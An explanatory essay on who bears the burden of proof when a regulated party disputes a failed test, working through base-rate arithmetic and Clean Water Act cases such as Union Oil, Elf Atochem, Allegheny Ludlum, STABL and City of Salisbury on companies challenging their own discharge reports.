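# Who must prove what when a regulated party contests a failed test

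## What it means to carry the burden of proof over a test result

The burden of proof determines which side of a dispute must bring evidence before a court or agency, and which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open. It matters a lot where regulators rely on tests. Factories sample their wastewater and smokestack gases, drug makers check batches before they sell them, laboratories analyse athletes' urine, and governments and companies have more recently begun to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. A party that fails one of these tests often replies that the test was wrong.

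In an invented case, a metal-plating plant in the United States has a permit to discharge water with up to 2.0 milligrams of zinc per litre. In March an inspector fills a bottle at the plant's outfall, and the laboratory reports 2.6. The regulator seeks a fine. The plant says its water was within the limit and the laboratory made a mistake. By the time anyone investigates, the laboratory has thrown the bottle away.

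### Two burdens and a standard

The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a point for the decision-maker to consider it. The regulator meets it by submitting the laboratory report. The plant may then have its own burden of production, which it cannot meet just by saying that laboratories make mistakes. It needs evidence such as a log showing that the technician skipped a calibration. The burden can shift between the sides as the case goes on.

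The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a claim for black lung benefits by Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years. The two sides' medical evidence was equally strong, and under a Labor Department rule known as "true doubt" a tie went to the miner. The Court threw the rule out. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies operate, puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise, and the Court read "burden of proof" there to mean the burden of persuasion. Ondecko wanted the order, so a tie had to count against him. In the zinc case the regulator wants the order, so by the same logic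 a tie favours the plant.

The *standard of proof* is how convinced the judge must be. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats it as a threshold, with the court finding for the plaintiff if it puts the probability of the contested fact above some percentage. Most American civil cases use the "preponderance of the evidence". In State of Vermont's *In re Appeal of Town of Cabot* (2000), a water-quality dispute, a state board explained this as being satisfied that a proposition is "more likely to be true than not true". "Clear and convincing evidence" and "beyond a reasonable doubt" are stricter. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) argues that courts should compare the probabilities of the two sides' accounts, and that the usual reading of preponderance as a fixed 50% threshold is mistaken. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the zinc exceeded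 the limit, both readings give the same result.

A *prima facie case* is enough evidence to support a finding unless the other side answers it. The laboratory report, with paperwork showing that the bottle came from this outfall, would probably be enough. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's rules for its penalty hearings, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), require the plant to present any defence it has once the agency has made that case. The agency still has the burden of persuasion, so it must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the violation occurred.

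With a *rebuttable presumption*, the decision-maker takes a fact as true until the other side brings sufficient evidence against it. In Ondecko's case, the judge presumed that the mines had caused the disease because a regulation required that inference for any miner with black lung who had worked there for at least ten years. A regulation could likewise tell judges to presume that an accredited laboratory's zinc reading is accurate, and the regulator would not have to defend the laboratory until the plant produced some sign of error. What happens after that depends on the presumption. According to the State of Vermont's *Act 250 Training Manual*, a guide to the state's land-use law, a discharge permit creates a presumption that the discharge will not cause undue water pollution. If an opponent rebuts it with credible evidence, the applicant, who has had the burden of persuasion throughout,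 must persuade the decision-maker with further evidence.

Finally, an *affirmative defence* accepts the alleged facts but adds others that excuse them, and the defendant must prove those additional facts. Suppose the permit excuses releases during floods, and the plant admits to 2.6 milligrams but says a flood had knocked out its treatment tanks. Under the EPA's hearing rules, the plant bears both burdens for this defence. A claim that the laboratory erred is different because it denies that there was a violation. If a legislature classed laboratory error as an affirmative defence, the regulator would win whenever the evidence of error was evenly balanced.

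### Four ways to say that the test was wrong

The plant's complaint could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

A plant that contests a failed test may mean that this measurement went wrong, for example because the inspector used a dirty bottle or a clerk typed 2.6 for 1.6. The City of Salisbury made this kind of objection when it blamed its laboratory. If the plant is right, the laboratory's other results may still be good. The records to check are the laboratory's calibration logs, custody forms, and results from the "blanks" of clean water that laboratories run to catch contamination.

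The plant may instead object that the method is unsound. For example, the prescribed procedure might give readings that are too high whenever the water also contains a lot of iron. A laboratory that followed the procedure properly would still get the wrong number, and so would any other laboratory. The plant would need validation studies to prove this, because the laboratory's logs would show no mistake. The objection also applies to every result the method has given in similar water, which is a reason for a regulator to want it raised when it adopts the method rather than during a dispute over a fine.

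A test result can also be accurate for the sample but unrepresentative of the plant's normal operation, as when the inspector took the sample in the first hour after a shutdown. That objection is quite strong if the permit limits the monthly average, but worthless if the limit applies to any single sample.

The remaining explanation is chance, because measurements vary. If the true concentration is 1.9 and readings commonly differ from it by 0.4 in either direction, a good laboratory using a good method will occasionally report 2.6. Nobody made a mistake, so there will be no record of one, and the plant can only point to the method's known rate of false failures. The designers of some toxicity tests set this rate in advance, starting from the "null hypothesis" that the water does no harm.

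A retest, meaning a new measurement after the failure, can resolve some of these but not others. A second analysis of the same bottle would expose the typing error and probably a chance reading. It would repeat the bias of an unsound method and the effect of any contamination that got in at the outfall, and it would not show whether the hour was typical. A fresh sample can address contamination at the outfall, but it measures the plant's water in April rather than in March, the month in question.

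### How many failures are real

Even when a test is fairly good, a failure may not be enough to settle the case. Two surgical examples from Hay and Spier help show why. A careful surgeon virtually never leaves an implement inside a patient, so a forgotten implement is strong evidence of carelessness. An unsuccessful operation is weak evidence, because operations often fail even when the surgeon is careful. The court's belief should depend on how much likelier the outcome is with a careless surgeon than with a careful one, and on how common carelessness was to begin with. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines the two.

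Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 plants once each, using a test that catches 95% of plants that violate the rule and wrongly fails 5% of plants that comply. A failed result looks much more like a surgical instrument left inside a patient, which is itself evidence of negligence, than like an unsuccessful operation, which is not.

| | 5% of plants violate | 20% of plants violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 50 | 200 |
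| Real failures (95% of violators) | 47.5 | 190 |
| Compliers | 950 | 800 |
| False failures (5% of compliers) | 47.5 | 40 |
| Share of failures that are real | 50% | 83% |

If one plant in twenty is in violation, a failed test alone makes a violation exactly as likely as not. The evidence is then evenly balanced, as in Ondecko, and the party with the burden of persuasion loses. If one plant in five is in violation, the same result on the same test should satisfy a judge who requires only that a violation be more likely than not.

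The arithmetic is easier to carry around as odds. A failure is 95/5, or 19, times as likely from a violator as from a complier. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Multiply it by the odds of a violation before the test:

- with 5% violators, 19 × (5/95) = 1, so even odds;
- with 20% violators, 19 × (20/80) = 4.75, so nearly five to one.

Kaplow (2013) observes in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that various legal decision rules can be expressed as likelihood ratio tests, which assign liability when the strength of the evidence exceeds some threshold. In this form, the "more likely than not" standard requires a likelihood ratio above 19 in the first population but only above 4 in the second.

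The parties can argue over whether to compare the plant with all permit holders, with metal platers, or with plants that have had clean records for ten years. If inspectors go where they already suspect trouble, the plants they test will include a higher proportion of violators than the industry as a whole. The parties' conduct is a poor guide to the probability of a violation because, as Hay and Spier point out, a plaintiff may bring a weak claim in the hope of a settlement, and a defendant's denial is not necessarily a good signal either. A second failed test would be much stronger evidence. If 5% of plants are violators, it raises the probability of a real violation from 50% to 95%, provided that the two tests err independently. A plant that objects to the test method is disputing that independence.

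### When to uphold a doubtful failure

Whether 50% or 83% is enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C1 be the cost of condemning a plant that complied, for instance a needless fine or shutdown. Let C2 be the cost of clearing a violator, with zinc still going into the river. Measure both against the correct decision, and let p be the probability of a real violation on all the evidence. Upholding the failure is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Setting the failure aside has an expected cost of p × C2. Upholding is the cheaper choice when

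(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, that is, when p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. Courts and textbooks tend to defend the standard this way. Kaplow (2012) collects examples in *Burden of Proof*, including Justice Harlan's remark in 1970 that in a private suit for money a wrong verdict for one side is generally no more serious than a wrong verdict for the other. If condemning a complier is ten times as bad as clearing a violator, the threshold rises to 10/11, about 91%, and a single failure is not enough in either column of the table. If clearing a violator is four times as bad as condemning a complier, the threshold drops to 20% and a single failure is enough in both columns. Only the ratio matters, so high stakes alone do not justify strict proof. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials, where high stakes make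 wrongful acquittals worse too. Multiplying both harms by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged.

The rule's weakness is that it takes the number of violators as given. If plants expect judges to uphold failed tests, they have more reason to maintain their filters, but they may also drop harmless and useful work for fear that a false failure will stand. Kaplow calls these effects deterrence and chilling, and argues that the right threshold depends on the tradeoff between them, which has almost nothing to do with 50%. He suspects that much of the appeal of 50% comes from its being the only obvious number between 0 and 100. He notes that nobody would use a 50% rule to decide on surgery without asking how much the operation helps the sick and harms the healthy. The formula above is roughly the rule a doctor would use. Kaplow thinks the medical analogy is fairly close when the law regulates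 future conduct, but less close when it works by influencing behaviour beforehand. The formula therefore fits a decision on whether the plant may keep discharging better than it fits a fine for last March's discharge.

### Which side should do the proving

Legal scholars usually give three reasons for placing a burden on one party: access to the evidence, the incentive to gather good evidence, and the relative harm of each kind of error.

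Access mostly bears on production. In Hay and Spier's model the party with the burden presents evidence only when the evidence is favourable, and the other party stays silent and saves the expense. The cheapest arrangement then puts the burden on the regulator when

P(failure if violating) × P(violating) × regulator's costs < P(failure if complying) × P(complying) × plant's costs,

where P stands for probability. The zinc numbers slot straight in. With 5% violators the probabilities on the two sides cancel, and the burden should go to whoever can get at the evidence more cheaply. With 20% violators it should go to the plant, unless the plant's costs are more than 4.75 times the regulator's.

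One reason to place the burden of proof on a party is that it has better access to the evidence. A plant has the logs if its own laboratory ran the analysis, but it may not even know which documents to ask for if the regulator's laboratory did. Hay and Spier use this reasoning to explain why American taxpayers generally bear the burden in disputes over unpaid tax, since taxpayers know their own finances. The reasoning can also apply to the government. A State of Vermont order on general discharge permits for whole watersheds required the state's environmental agency to produce its evidence first, as the party "in the best position to know the details" of its own programme.

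However, Hay and Spier's model assumes that both parties know what the evidence contains, and this assumption fits test disputes poorly. If it holds, and the plant could have produced conclusive proof of compliance but did not, the court can infer that the plant did not comply. But once the bottle is gone, perhaps nobody knows what was in it. In that case, a burden of production cannot make anyone reveal the truth and only determines who loses.

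The burden of proof gives the party carrying it a reason to secure good evidence before any dispute. Parisi, Pi and Guerra, in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, use "evidence technology" to mean spending before an accident that yields more and better evidence afterwards. A plant that knows it will have to prove laboratory error has a reason to hire a careful laboratory and to split the sample, keeping half for a second laboratory to test. If the regulator has to prove that there was no error, the regulator has the same reason.

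The incentive can also backfire. Parisi and Frezza (2023), in *Burdens of Proof in Establishing Negligence*, say it is well known that the burden affects decisions to invest in information, and cite W. E. Wagner's work on toxic-injury suits, which has "Choosing Ignorance" in its title. A company that pays only if someone else can prove harm may prefer not to find out whether it caused any. A plant that is held responsible for every failed test it cannot disprove may also test itself as seldom as the law allows.

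The size of these effects is unclear. Under Hay and Spier's assumptions, who bears the burden does not change how careful people are, as long as the law requires an efficient level of care, but they do not claim that this holds in reality. *Preponderance of Evidence*, a theoretical paper on negligence, drops the assumption of equal access and finds that the preponderance standard gives potential wrongdoers the strongest incentive to take care. Both papers model accidents and lawsuits, not permit tests.

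Under a preponderance standard, shifting the burden of persuasion from the regulator to the plant changes the outcome only in a tie. A legislature that thought clearing a violator was four times as bad as condemning a complier would want failures upheld whenever the probability of a violation exceeded 20%. It would then also have to change the standard, by requiring the plant to show compliance with about 80% confidence. But ties do happen. The Supreme Court had two before it in 1994, Ondecko's case and that of a widow whose husband had died of cancer after an injury at work, and a missing bottle makes another tie likely.

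The reasons for assigning the burden can also conflict, as when a plant holds all the logs but would be ruined by a false failure. The law can then split the burden, as the EPA's hearing rules do. The plant must come forward with its evidence of laboratory error, and the agency must still persuade the judge that the zinc was over the limit.

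## Whether a company may dispute its own pollution reports

An inspector took the sample in the zinc case, but companies usually take their own under the Clean Water Act, the 1972 statute that governs discharges into American waters. The Act forbids discharging pollutants without authorisation, which a factory gets through a permit from the EPA or from a state that runs the permit programme in the EPA's place. The permit sets a limit for each pollutant and a schedule for sampling. The factory analyses the samples or pays a laboratory to do it, then sends the figures to the regulator in a discharge monitoring report. A company that reports 2.6 milligrams of zinc against a limit of 2.0 has given the regulator evidence that it violated its permit.

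Someone at the company must sign a certificate for its pollution reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, quoted the certificate in *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987). The signer declares "under penalty of law" that qualified people gathered the data and that the information is, to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief, "true, accurate, and complete". Knowingly filing false figures is a crime, and a company that later learns of a mistake in a report must promptly tell the regulator.

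The reports are open to the public, and the Act allows private citizens, as well as the government, to sue over violations. An environmental group can read a factory's reports, count the figures above the limit and go to court. Judges often decide these cases by *summary judgment*, which means without a trial, because the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. In *Public Interest Research v. Elf Atochem* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey explained why enforcement requires little investigation. The permit holder has to compile the proof, and liability is strict, so the court need not ask whether the company was careless or acted in good faith. The Senate report on the 1972 legislation described the aim as avoiding "lengthy fact finding, investigations, and negotiations at the time of enforcement".

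In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that using a company's required reports against it amounts to forced self-incrimination. *United States v. Ward* concerned an oil spill that the defendant had reported as the Act required. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment's protection did not apply because it covers criminal cases and the penalties were civil. Plaintiffs could therefore use the reports, but courts still had to decide what to do when a company said its own report was wrong.

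### Reports the company cannot take back

Union Oil ran a refinery at Rodeo, on San Pablo Bay in California. In 1984 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the company over 76 violations recorded in the refinery's own reports for 1979 to 1983. After a five-day trial, the district court excused all of them. It attributed about fifty to unusually heavy rain and a few to "very unusual human errors". For thirteen more, it accepted that the refinery had either stayed within the limit or made a mistake in sampling or analysis.

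The Ninth Circuit reversed. The rain argument was an affirmative defence, known as "upset", for exceptional incidents beyond the company's control. EPA rules put the burden of proving an upset on the permit holder, and Union Oil's permit did not include the defence. The sampling argument, which covered seven exceedances, was a plain denial that the violations had happened. The court refused to hear that too, holding that a permit holder whose reports show an exceedance "may not impeach its own reports by showing sampling error".

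The court thought that allowing the defence would lead to countless hours of litigation over complicated facts, which Congress had wanted to avoid. It also worried that a citizen group might sue based on the public reports, only to learn that the company had private records showing that a sampling error had made those reports meaningless. The court said its most important reason was that the defence would reward companies for "sloppy laboratory practices".

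A company could apparently still argue about whether its reported figures broke the permit limit, though not about whether the figures were right. Union Oil also had some evidence that two other entries, one for oil and grease and one for oxygen demand, did not exceed its permit limits, and the court sent those back for the trial judge to decide whether they were violations.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut took the same position in *Connecticut Fund for Environment, Inc. v. Upjohn Co* (1987), a citizen suit against a chemical manufacturer. The court wrote that the company "may not now refute its own report on the results of its testing". According to Porsia's *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum Corp* (2004), a later critique of the case law, the court conceded that Upjohn had a credible basis for blaming the laboratory. But it rejected the defence as a matter of law,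 partly because any scientific process can be refined and Congress had not meant judges to rule on such refinements.

A ruling from the same district a year earlier applied this strictness to chance variation. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Connecticut Fund for the Env't v. Stewart-Warner Corp* (1986) summarises the holding: an illegal discharge need not be statistically significant for the company to be liable. If the plant whose zinc is really 1.9 cannot dispute its own figures, it is liable for the occasional month when its good laboratory reports 2.6. It can protect itself by keeping the zinc well below 2.0, at extra cost, so that a high reading still passes. Koorse (1989), a lawyer who adapted his article from a speech on behalf of the Utility Water Act Group, argued that the Constitution requires the EPA to allow for this kind of variability in its regulations, and that the agency's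 attempts to do so were inadequate. He was writing for the regulated side, but an allowance in the regulations would deal with the variability once, for everybody, and leave less of it to argue about in court.

The Supreme Court vacated the Union Oil decision in 1988 for a reason unrelated to the sampling rule. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), it had held that citizens cannot sue over violations that are wholly in the past, and the Ninth Circuit (1988) had to reconsider Union Oil under that rule. The Ninth Circuit reinstated its holding in July 1988, but liability now depended on the Sierra Club's proving that violations were continuing or reasonably likely to recur, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of Cal* (1988) records. The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Reinstates Decision That Union Oil Co. Violated Clean Water Laws* (1988) put the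 number of violations at 74, the original 76 less the two sent back for fact-finding.

### A monitoring violation in place of a discharge violation

*Elf Atochem* tested the strict rule in a case where the laboratory did seem unreliable. Two environmental groups had sued over a plastics plant in Thorofare, New Jersey, then owned by Pennwalt. They sought judgment on 1,688 discharge violations, 667 monitoring violations and 28 reporting violations. Pennwalt blamed most or all of the discharge violations on National Environmental Testing, the state-certified laboratory that had analysed its wastewater.

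In September 1989, around the time of the lawsuit, Pennwalt began splitting its samples and sending half to a second laboratory. Over four months, the first laboratory reported eight exceedances in samples that the second found within the limit, and the second reported two in samples that the first found compliant. Pennwalt then brought in a third laboratory. On three occasions when the first laboratory reported an exceedance, the other two measured levels well below the limit. Meanwhile, the EPA had sent the first laboratory samples whose concentrations the agency already knew, and had rated the results unacceptable for nine of the ten pollutants and properties tested. Two audits in February 1990 found substantial departures from proper procedure.

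Chief Judge Gerry saw a cogent argument for the Connecticut position. He agreed that the Act makes permit holders responsible for accurate measurement, and that letting them escape all liability by blaming a laboratory would be inconsistent with it. But he thought that a company with a bad laboratory had broken its duty to monitor. Erroneous results, like a failure to sample, leave no way of knowing whether the company exceeded the limit. A company that takes no samples commits a monitoring violation, and he held that a company whose laboratory produces unreliable figures does too. Liability for monitoring violations is also strict, so the laboratory's fault is no defense. For each result that the company proves wrong, it is liable for a monitoring violation instead of a discharge violation.

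Trading a discharge violation for a monitoring violation may save the company less than it seems. The statutory maximum was $25,000 per violation of either kind, and Judge Gerry put the most that Pennwalt could owe at almost $60 million for all 2,383 violations. Any saving comes when the judge sets the penalty, because the Act tells judges to weigh the seriousness of the violation and the company's good-faith efforts to comply. Gerry expected a monitoring violation to count as less serious in most cases, but said one that came from a bad-faith attempt to get round the Act could still deserve the strictest penalty.

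Porsia objects that lower penalties reward companies for neglecting their duty to monitor. Whether they do depends on how heavily judges penalize monitoring violations. A company that expects to break its limits has a reason to use a careless laboratory if the penalty for a monitoring violation is a tenth of that for a discharge violation, but little reason if the two penalties are nearly equal.

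The substitution can also resolve the tie that a missing bottle can produce. Gerry pointed out that proving a laboratory made a mistake does not prove that the water was clean. If two out of three laboratories put a sample below the limit, a court can infer that there was probably no violation. But if two laboratories disagree and neither is consistently higher, the court can conclude only that the results are inaccurate. If it can decide only whether the discharge broke the limit, it has to let one side win without evidence. If it can find a monitoring violation instead, it can hold the company liable for the uncertainty without claiming to know whether the discharge broke the limit.

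Gerry read the facts generously for Pennwalt. The company had split samples only from September 1989, but he let it contest every discharge violation that the laboratory had measured, back to 1985, because the laboratory had failed each time anyone checked it and a reasonable jury could infer that the earlier results were wrong too. As far as he could tell, no defendant in his district had got that far before. His ruling only refused the groups summary judgment on those violations and did not find that the laboratory had erred. The one discharge violation that stood came from July 1990, after Pennwalt had changed laboratories, when the plant released 72,000 gallons of partly treated wastewater.

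### The contaminated reagent

The question reached an appeals court again in the Third Circuit's *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation* (2004). Allegheny Ludlum made speciality steel at five plants in western Pennsylvania. The United States sued it in June 1995, chiefly over discharges that the company itself had reported as above its limits. Some of those reports concerned zinc.

According to Allegheny Ludlum, it had looked for the source of the zinc without success, and in February 1996 it began checking its own laboratory. It split samples with two outside laboratories, whose results agreed with each other and were significantly lower than the company's. This suggested a problem in the company's laboratory but did not identify the cause. In March, the company gave each outside laboratory one set of raw samples and one set that its own laboratory had already put through digestion,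 the chemical treatment that prepares a sample for measurement. The outside laboratories found low zinc in the samples they digested themselves and high zinc in those the company had digested. The measuring instruments were evidently fine, and the digestion was adding zinc. The company traced the problem to a contaminated reagent, one of the chemicals used in digestion. After it switched to another reagent, it reported no more zinc exceedances.

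The district court did not let the company use this as a defense to the zinc claims at trial. It ruled beforehand that the Act could be read as "assigning the risk of inaccuracy to the company", and gave the government judgment on that issue. The case ended with 1,122 days of violations between July 1990 and February 1997 and a penalty of $8,244,670. The total number of days covers the whole case, including violations that the company had admitted and others that the jury found, so it does not measure the reagent's effect. The court set the penalty by doubling the roughly $4.1 million that the company had gained by delaying spending on pollution control, and did not base it on the zinc.

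The Third Circuit unanimously rejected the ban on the laboratory evidence. It held that a report of an exceedance meets the government's burden of production. Nothing in the Act, and no regulation that the judges knew of, makes the report conclusive, so the government must still convince the judge or jury that the company broke its permit. A footnote adds that the "laboratory error defense" is evidence on whether there was a violation, not an affirmative defence, so the burden of persuasion stays with the government.

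The government's best argument was strict liability, which the Connecticut court had also relied on. The Third Circuit answered that strict liability removes the need to prove a state of mind, such as intent or negligence, but not the need to prove the act. A driver can be guilty of speeding without knowing how fast the car was going, but can still argue that the radar gun was faulty. The government had charged the company with putting too much zinc in the water, and a mistaken report of too much zinc does not establish that it did so.

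The court found support in the rule that companies must correct inaccurate reports, since correcting a report would have little point if the report were conclusive. The Act also punishes bad monitoring and uncorrected reports directly, so there was no need to punish them by assuming that a discharge had occurred. On this point the court found the reasoning in *Elf Atochem* persuasive, but it said only that the facts behind a laboratory error would likely support a monitoring violation, not that they always would. The judges were "underwhelmed" by the argument about extra litigation and thought fairness mattered more.

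Two features of the decision limit its reach. The court cited *Union Oil* as vacated on other grounds without mentioning that the Ninth Circuit had reinstated it, which makes the opposing authority look weaker than it was. The judges also did not consider any EPA interpretation of the rules, because the government had not asked them to defer to one. They relied on the absence of a regulation making reports conclusive, so the EPA could perhaps try to write one.

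The Third Circuit sent the zinc claims back to the district court to weigh the laboratory evidence properly. It also set aside the whole penalty, because the 12.73% interest rate used in the calculation might have vastly overstated the company's gain, and because the district court had lacked guidance on how to count violations of monthly averages. The original judge had resigned by then, so the two sides faced having to build a record for a new judge.

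### Why the direction of the error matters

The Third Circuit limited its holding to overreporting, where the laboratory's figure is higher than the true level. It had no sympathy for a company that underreports its pollution, exceeds its permit and then argues that laboratory error kept it from knowing.

The distinction is logically sound. In the underreporting case, the discharge did exceed the limit, and the laboratory's mistake explains only why the company did not know, which is irrelevant under strict liability. In the overreporting case, the mistake is relevant to whether the discharge exceeded the limit. Both results follow from the court's reading of strict liability, so it did not need a separate rule for each kind of error.

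The court also made a weaker argument about incentives. The judges could not see why any company would deliberately report more zinc than it discharged when the reports led to fines. They called overreporting "almost certainly involuntary" and suspected that it was rare. They may be right about deliberate overreporting, but the Ninth Circuit had been worried about carelessness. A careless laboratory can err in both directions, as Pennwalt's apparently did, and a company will contest only the errors that overstate its discharges.

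Suppose the zinc in a plant's water is really 2.3 milligrams every month, and the limit is 2.0. A careful laboratory would report about 2.3 each time, and the plant would be liable every month. A careless laboratory is equally likely to read 0.5 too low or 0.5 too high. In half the months it reports 1.8, and nobody investigates. In the other half it reports 2.8, and the plant produces evidence that its laboratory is unreliable. If that evidence were enough, the plant would never be held liable for a discharge violation, although it breaks its permit every month. The 2.8 does overstate the true figure, but the plant cannot show that the true figure was below 2.0.

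The timing in both cases also fits the government's prediction that, if courts allowed the defence, companies would wait for a lawsuit before checking their figures. Pennwalt hired its second laboratory around the time it was sued, and Allegheny Ludlum began to examine its own laboratory about eight months after the government filed its complaint. But these are only two cases, and Allegheny Ludlum already faced fines for every exceedance it reported. If those fines did not make it suspect the reagent sooner, a stricter rule of evidence might not have done so either.

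Porsia objects that the decision will hurt citizen groups that sue. She argues that they will no longer know whether they are prosecuting a real violation or a "mirage" created by a laboratory, and that they may not recover the litigation costs that the Act lets courts award them. The first problem arises in any case where the defendant has better evidence than the plaintiff. It is a good reason to make companies disclose their laboratory records early, but a weaker reason to hold them liable for discharges that did not happen. The second problem is less serious if the court finds a monitoring violation instead, because the group has then exposed a real breach of the permit.

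### Bad equipment is not enough

The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America; State of Nebraska v. STABL, Inc* (2015) dealt directly with the problem of a careless laboratory. STABL had owned a rendering plant in Lexington, Nebraska, which processed dead cattle and sent its wastewater to the city's treatment works. STABL paid the city to do the testing, and STABL's general manager signed the reports. They showed that the plant had repeatedly exceeded its limits for ammonia, oil and grease, suspended solids and oxygen demand.

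When the federal and state governments sued, STABL first tried to keep the reports out of evidence as hearsay, second-hand statements that a court will not normally accept as proof. The court replied that STABL had adopted the reports' contents as its own admissions by certifying them, even though the city had taken the measurements. STABL then argued that the figures were unreliable. It said that nobody had calibrated the flow meters and that one had rusted off. The city also sampled on Tuesdays, when the water had been standing in the tanks for a couple of extra days.

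Neither argument got STABL to a trial on liability. The argument about Tuesdays failed because the company itself had a duty to take representative samples. The argument about the meters failed because STABL had no evidence that a faulty meter was more likely to read high than low, or that correct measurements would have been within the limits. The Eighth Circuit upheld summary judgment and a penalty of $2,285,874. STABL had also sold the plant in 2010 for $1 million less than it might have received, to cover the treatment system the plant needed to comply. The need for that system makes it unlikely that the reported failures were false.

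On the law, the court sided with the Third Circuit against the Ninth, whose decision it correctly listed as reinstated. A company may challenge its own reports, and evidence of overreporting can be relevant. The court accepted that no compliant company would want a laboratory that exaggerates its pollution. But it said that a company that meant to break its limits "could simply ensure that its laboratory results were impeachable". It therefore required a company disputing its own reports to offer at least some evidence that the true levels were within the permit. Proof that the methods were unreliable is not enough by itself. This court would rightly rule against the imaginary plant with 2.3 milligrams of zinc.

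Pennwalt would probably have done worse here too. The Eighth Circuit cited *Elf Atochem* for the point that a second laboratory's passing result can defeat summary judgment, which covers the samples Pennwalt had split. Pennwalt also had a 1986 letter in which the laboratory admitted a testing error over two lead results and reported that a rerun had found the lead undetectable. But for most of the earlier violations, it had only general evidence of bad work by a laboratory whose errors made results sometimes too high and sometimes too low. That does little to show whether Pennwalt's discharges were within the limits. Allegheny Ludlum has better evidence than this because it identified an error that always raised the zinc figure, but the company would still need to show that the corrected figures were below the limit on the days in question.

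Gardner (2015), in *Links in the Chain*, a law firm's note on the decision, told permit holders that disavowing a report in a penalty case is "nearly impossible", and that the time to question a result is before the case gets to court. This is sound practical advice, since a company can still split a sample on the day it takes it. But it slightly overstates the law, because the Eighth Circuit did not rule out challenges by companies with a second measurement.

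The court also called the company's task a "heavy burden", a phrase from the New Jersey cases, but did not say whether it meant the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. The phrase is reasonable if it refers to production, because the company must offer specific evidence and a signed admission is hard to rebut. If it refers to persuasion, it conflicts with the Third Circuit's footnote, under which the government loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Eighth Circuit did not have to decide who wins when the evidence is balanced, because STABL had no evidence that its water was within the limits.

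## What evidence a city needed to blame its laboratory

The EPA's Environmental Appeals Board, which reviews penalty decisions by the agency's hearing judges, interpreted the phrase "heavy burden" 13 years before the STABL case. In *City of Salisbury, Maryland* (2002), the Board had to decide what a city needed to show when it blamed its laboratory for high readings of metals in its sewage sludge.

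Sewage sludge is the solid material left after a treatment works cleans a city's wastewater. Farmers use it as fertiliser because it contains nitrogen and phosphorus. It can also contain copper, cadmium and other metals, which stay in the soil for a long time, so EPA rules limit the metals in sludge spread on land.

Salisbury, Maryland, spread its sludge on fields. Its own reports recorded five exceedances of the limits for metals, and the city had marked those reports as "atypical". The case concerned 27 violations and a penalty of $16,000. The Board decided it in January 2002, two years before the Third Circuit ruled on Allegheny Ludlum's reagent. *Union Oil*, a Ninth Circuit decision, did not bind the Board because Maryland is outside that circuit.

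### From the reports to the judge's decision

Section 22.24 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evidence* (2010) and the provisions printed with it set the burdens in an EPA penalty hearing. The wording was unchanged in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Burden of presentation; burden of persuasion; preponderance of the evidence standard*.

Salisbury's own reports gave the EPA its prima facie case. The agency did not have to call the laboratory's chemist or prove that the instruments worked.

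The city then had to present its defence. The rule uses "defense" here to mean any answer to the complaint, including a plain denial. The respondent, the party accused, has to persuade the judge only of affirmative defences, which the rule covers in its next sentence. Salisbury's claim that the laboratory was wrong was a denial, so the city had to produce evidence, but the EPA kept the burden of persuasion throughout. If the evidence had been evenly balanced, the city would have won.

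The evidence rules make it fairly easy to put laboratory records before the judge, who must admit evidence unless it is irrelevant, immaterial, unduly repetitious, unreliable or of little value as proof. If a witness, such as a laboratory technician, has died or is otherwise unavailable, the judge may accept a sworn statement instead. But a party generally cannot use documents it did not give the other side at least 15 days before the hearing. This deadline partly answers the Ninth Circuit's worry about companies with private records of sampling errors, because the agency will see the records before the hearing. By then, however, the agency may already have spent money bringing the case.

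### What made the burden heavy

Courts had said that a company disputing its own reports faces a "heavy burden". The Board took the phrase to describe the kind of evidence Salisbury needed to prove laboratory error, not a stricter standard of proof such as clear and convincing evidence. Evidence that cast real doubt on the disputed results would count under the ordinary standard, but general doubts about laboratories would not be enough.

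This reading follows from the hearing rule, which sets one standard of proof for every disputed matter. The Board would have departed from that rule by demanding clear and convincing proof of laboratory error.

The distinction would matter to a city with a good second measurement. Suppose the limit for copper is 1,500 milligrams per kilogram of sludge. The city's usual laboratory reports 1,650, and an equally good second laboratory tests half of the same sample and reports 1,350. If nothing else favours either result, the evidence is evenly balanced. The city wins under the Board's reading because the EPA has failed to persuade the judge. It would lose if "heavy burden" meant that the city had to prove the first result wrong, and it would lose more clearly if the proof had to be clear and convincing.

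The distinction makes little difference to a city without a second measurement or anything comparable. Salisbury, which had neither, lost because it had not produced the right kind of evidence, and it would also have lost under a stricter standard of proof.

Requiring a certain kind of evidence can also be demanding in itself. Suppose 10 of a city's 1,000 sludge batches really exceed a limit, and the laboratory catches all of them. It also wrongly reports an exceedance in 2% of the 990 clean batches, or about 20. Only a third of the failing results are then real. A judge who knew only these figures should conclude that any particular failure is probably false. The city could win on a strict application of "more likely than not" without examining the disputed batch at all.

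A judge who insists on evidence about the disputed result will reject that argument, and has decent reasons to. Usually nobody knows a laboratory's rate of false failures this precisely, and the argument would let a city with a good record escape liability for its first real violation. The city could also have checked the batch. But requiring such evidence means that some cities will be held liable for violations that probably did not happen.

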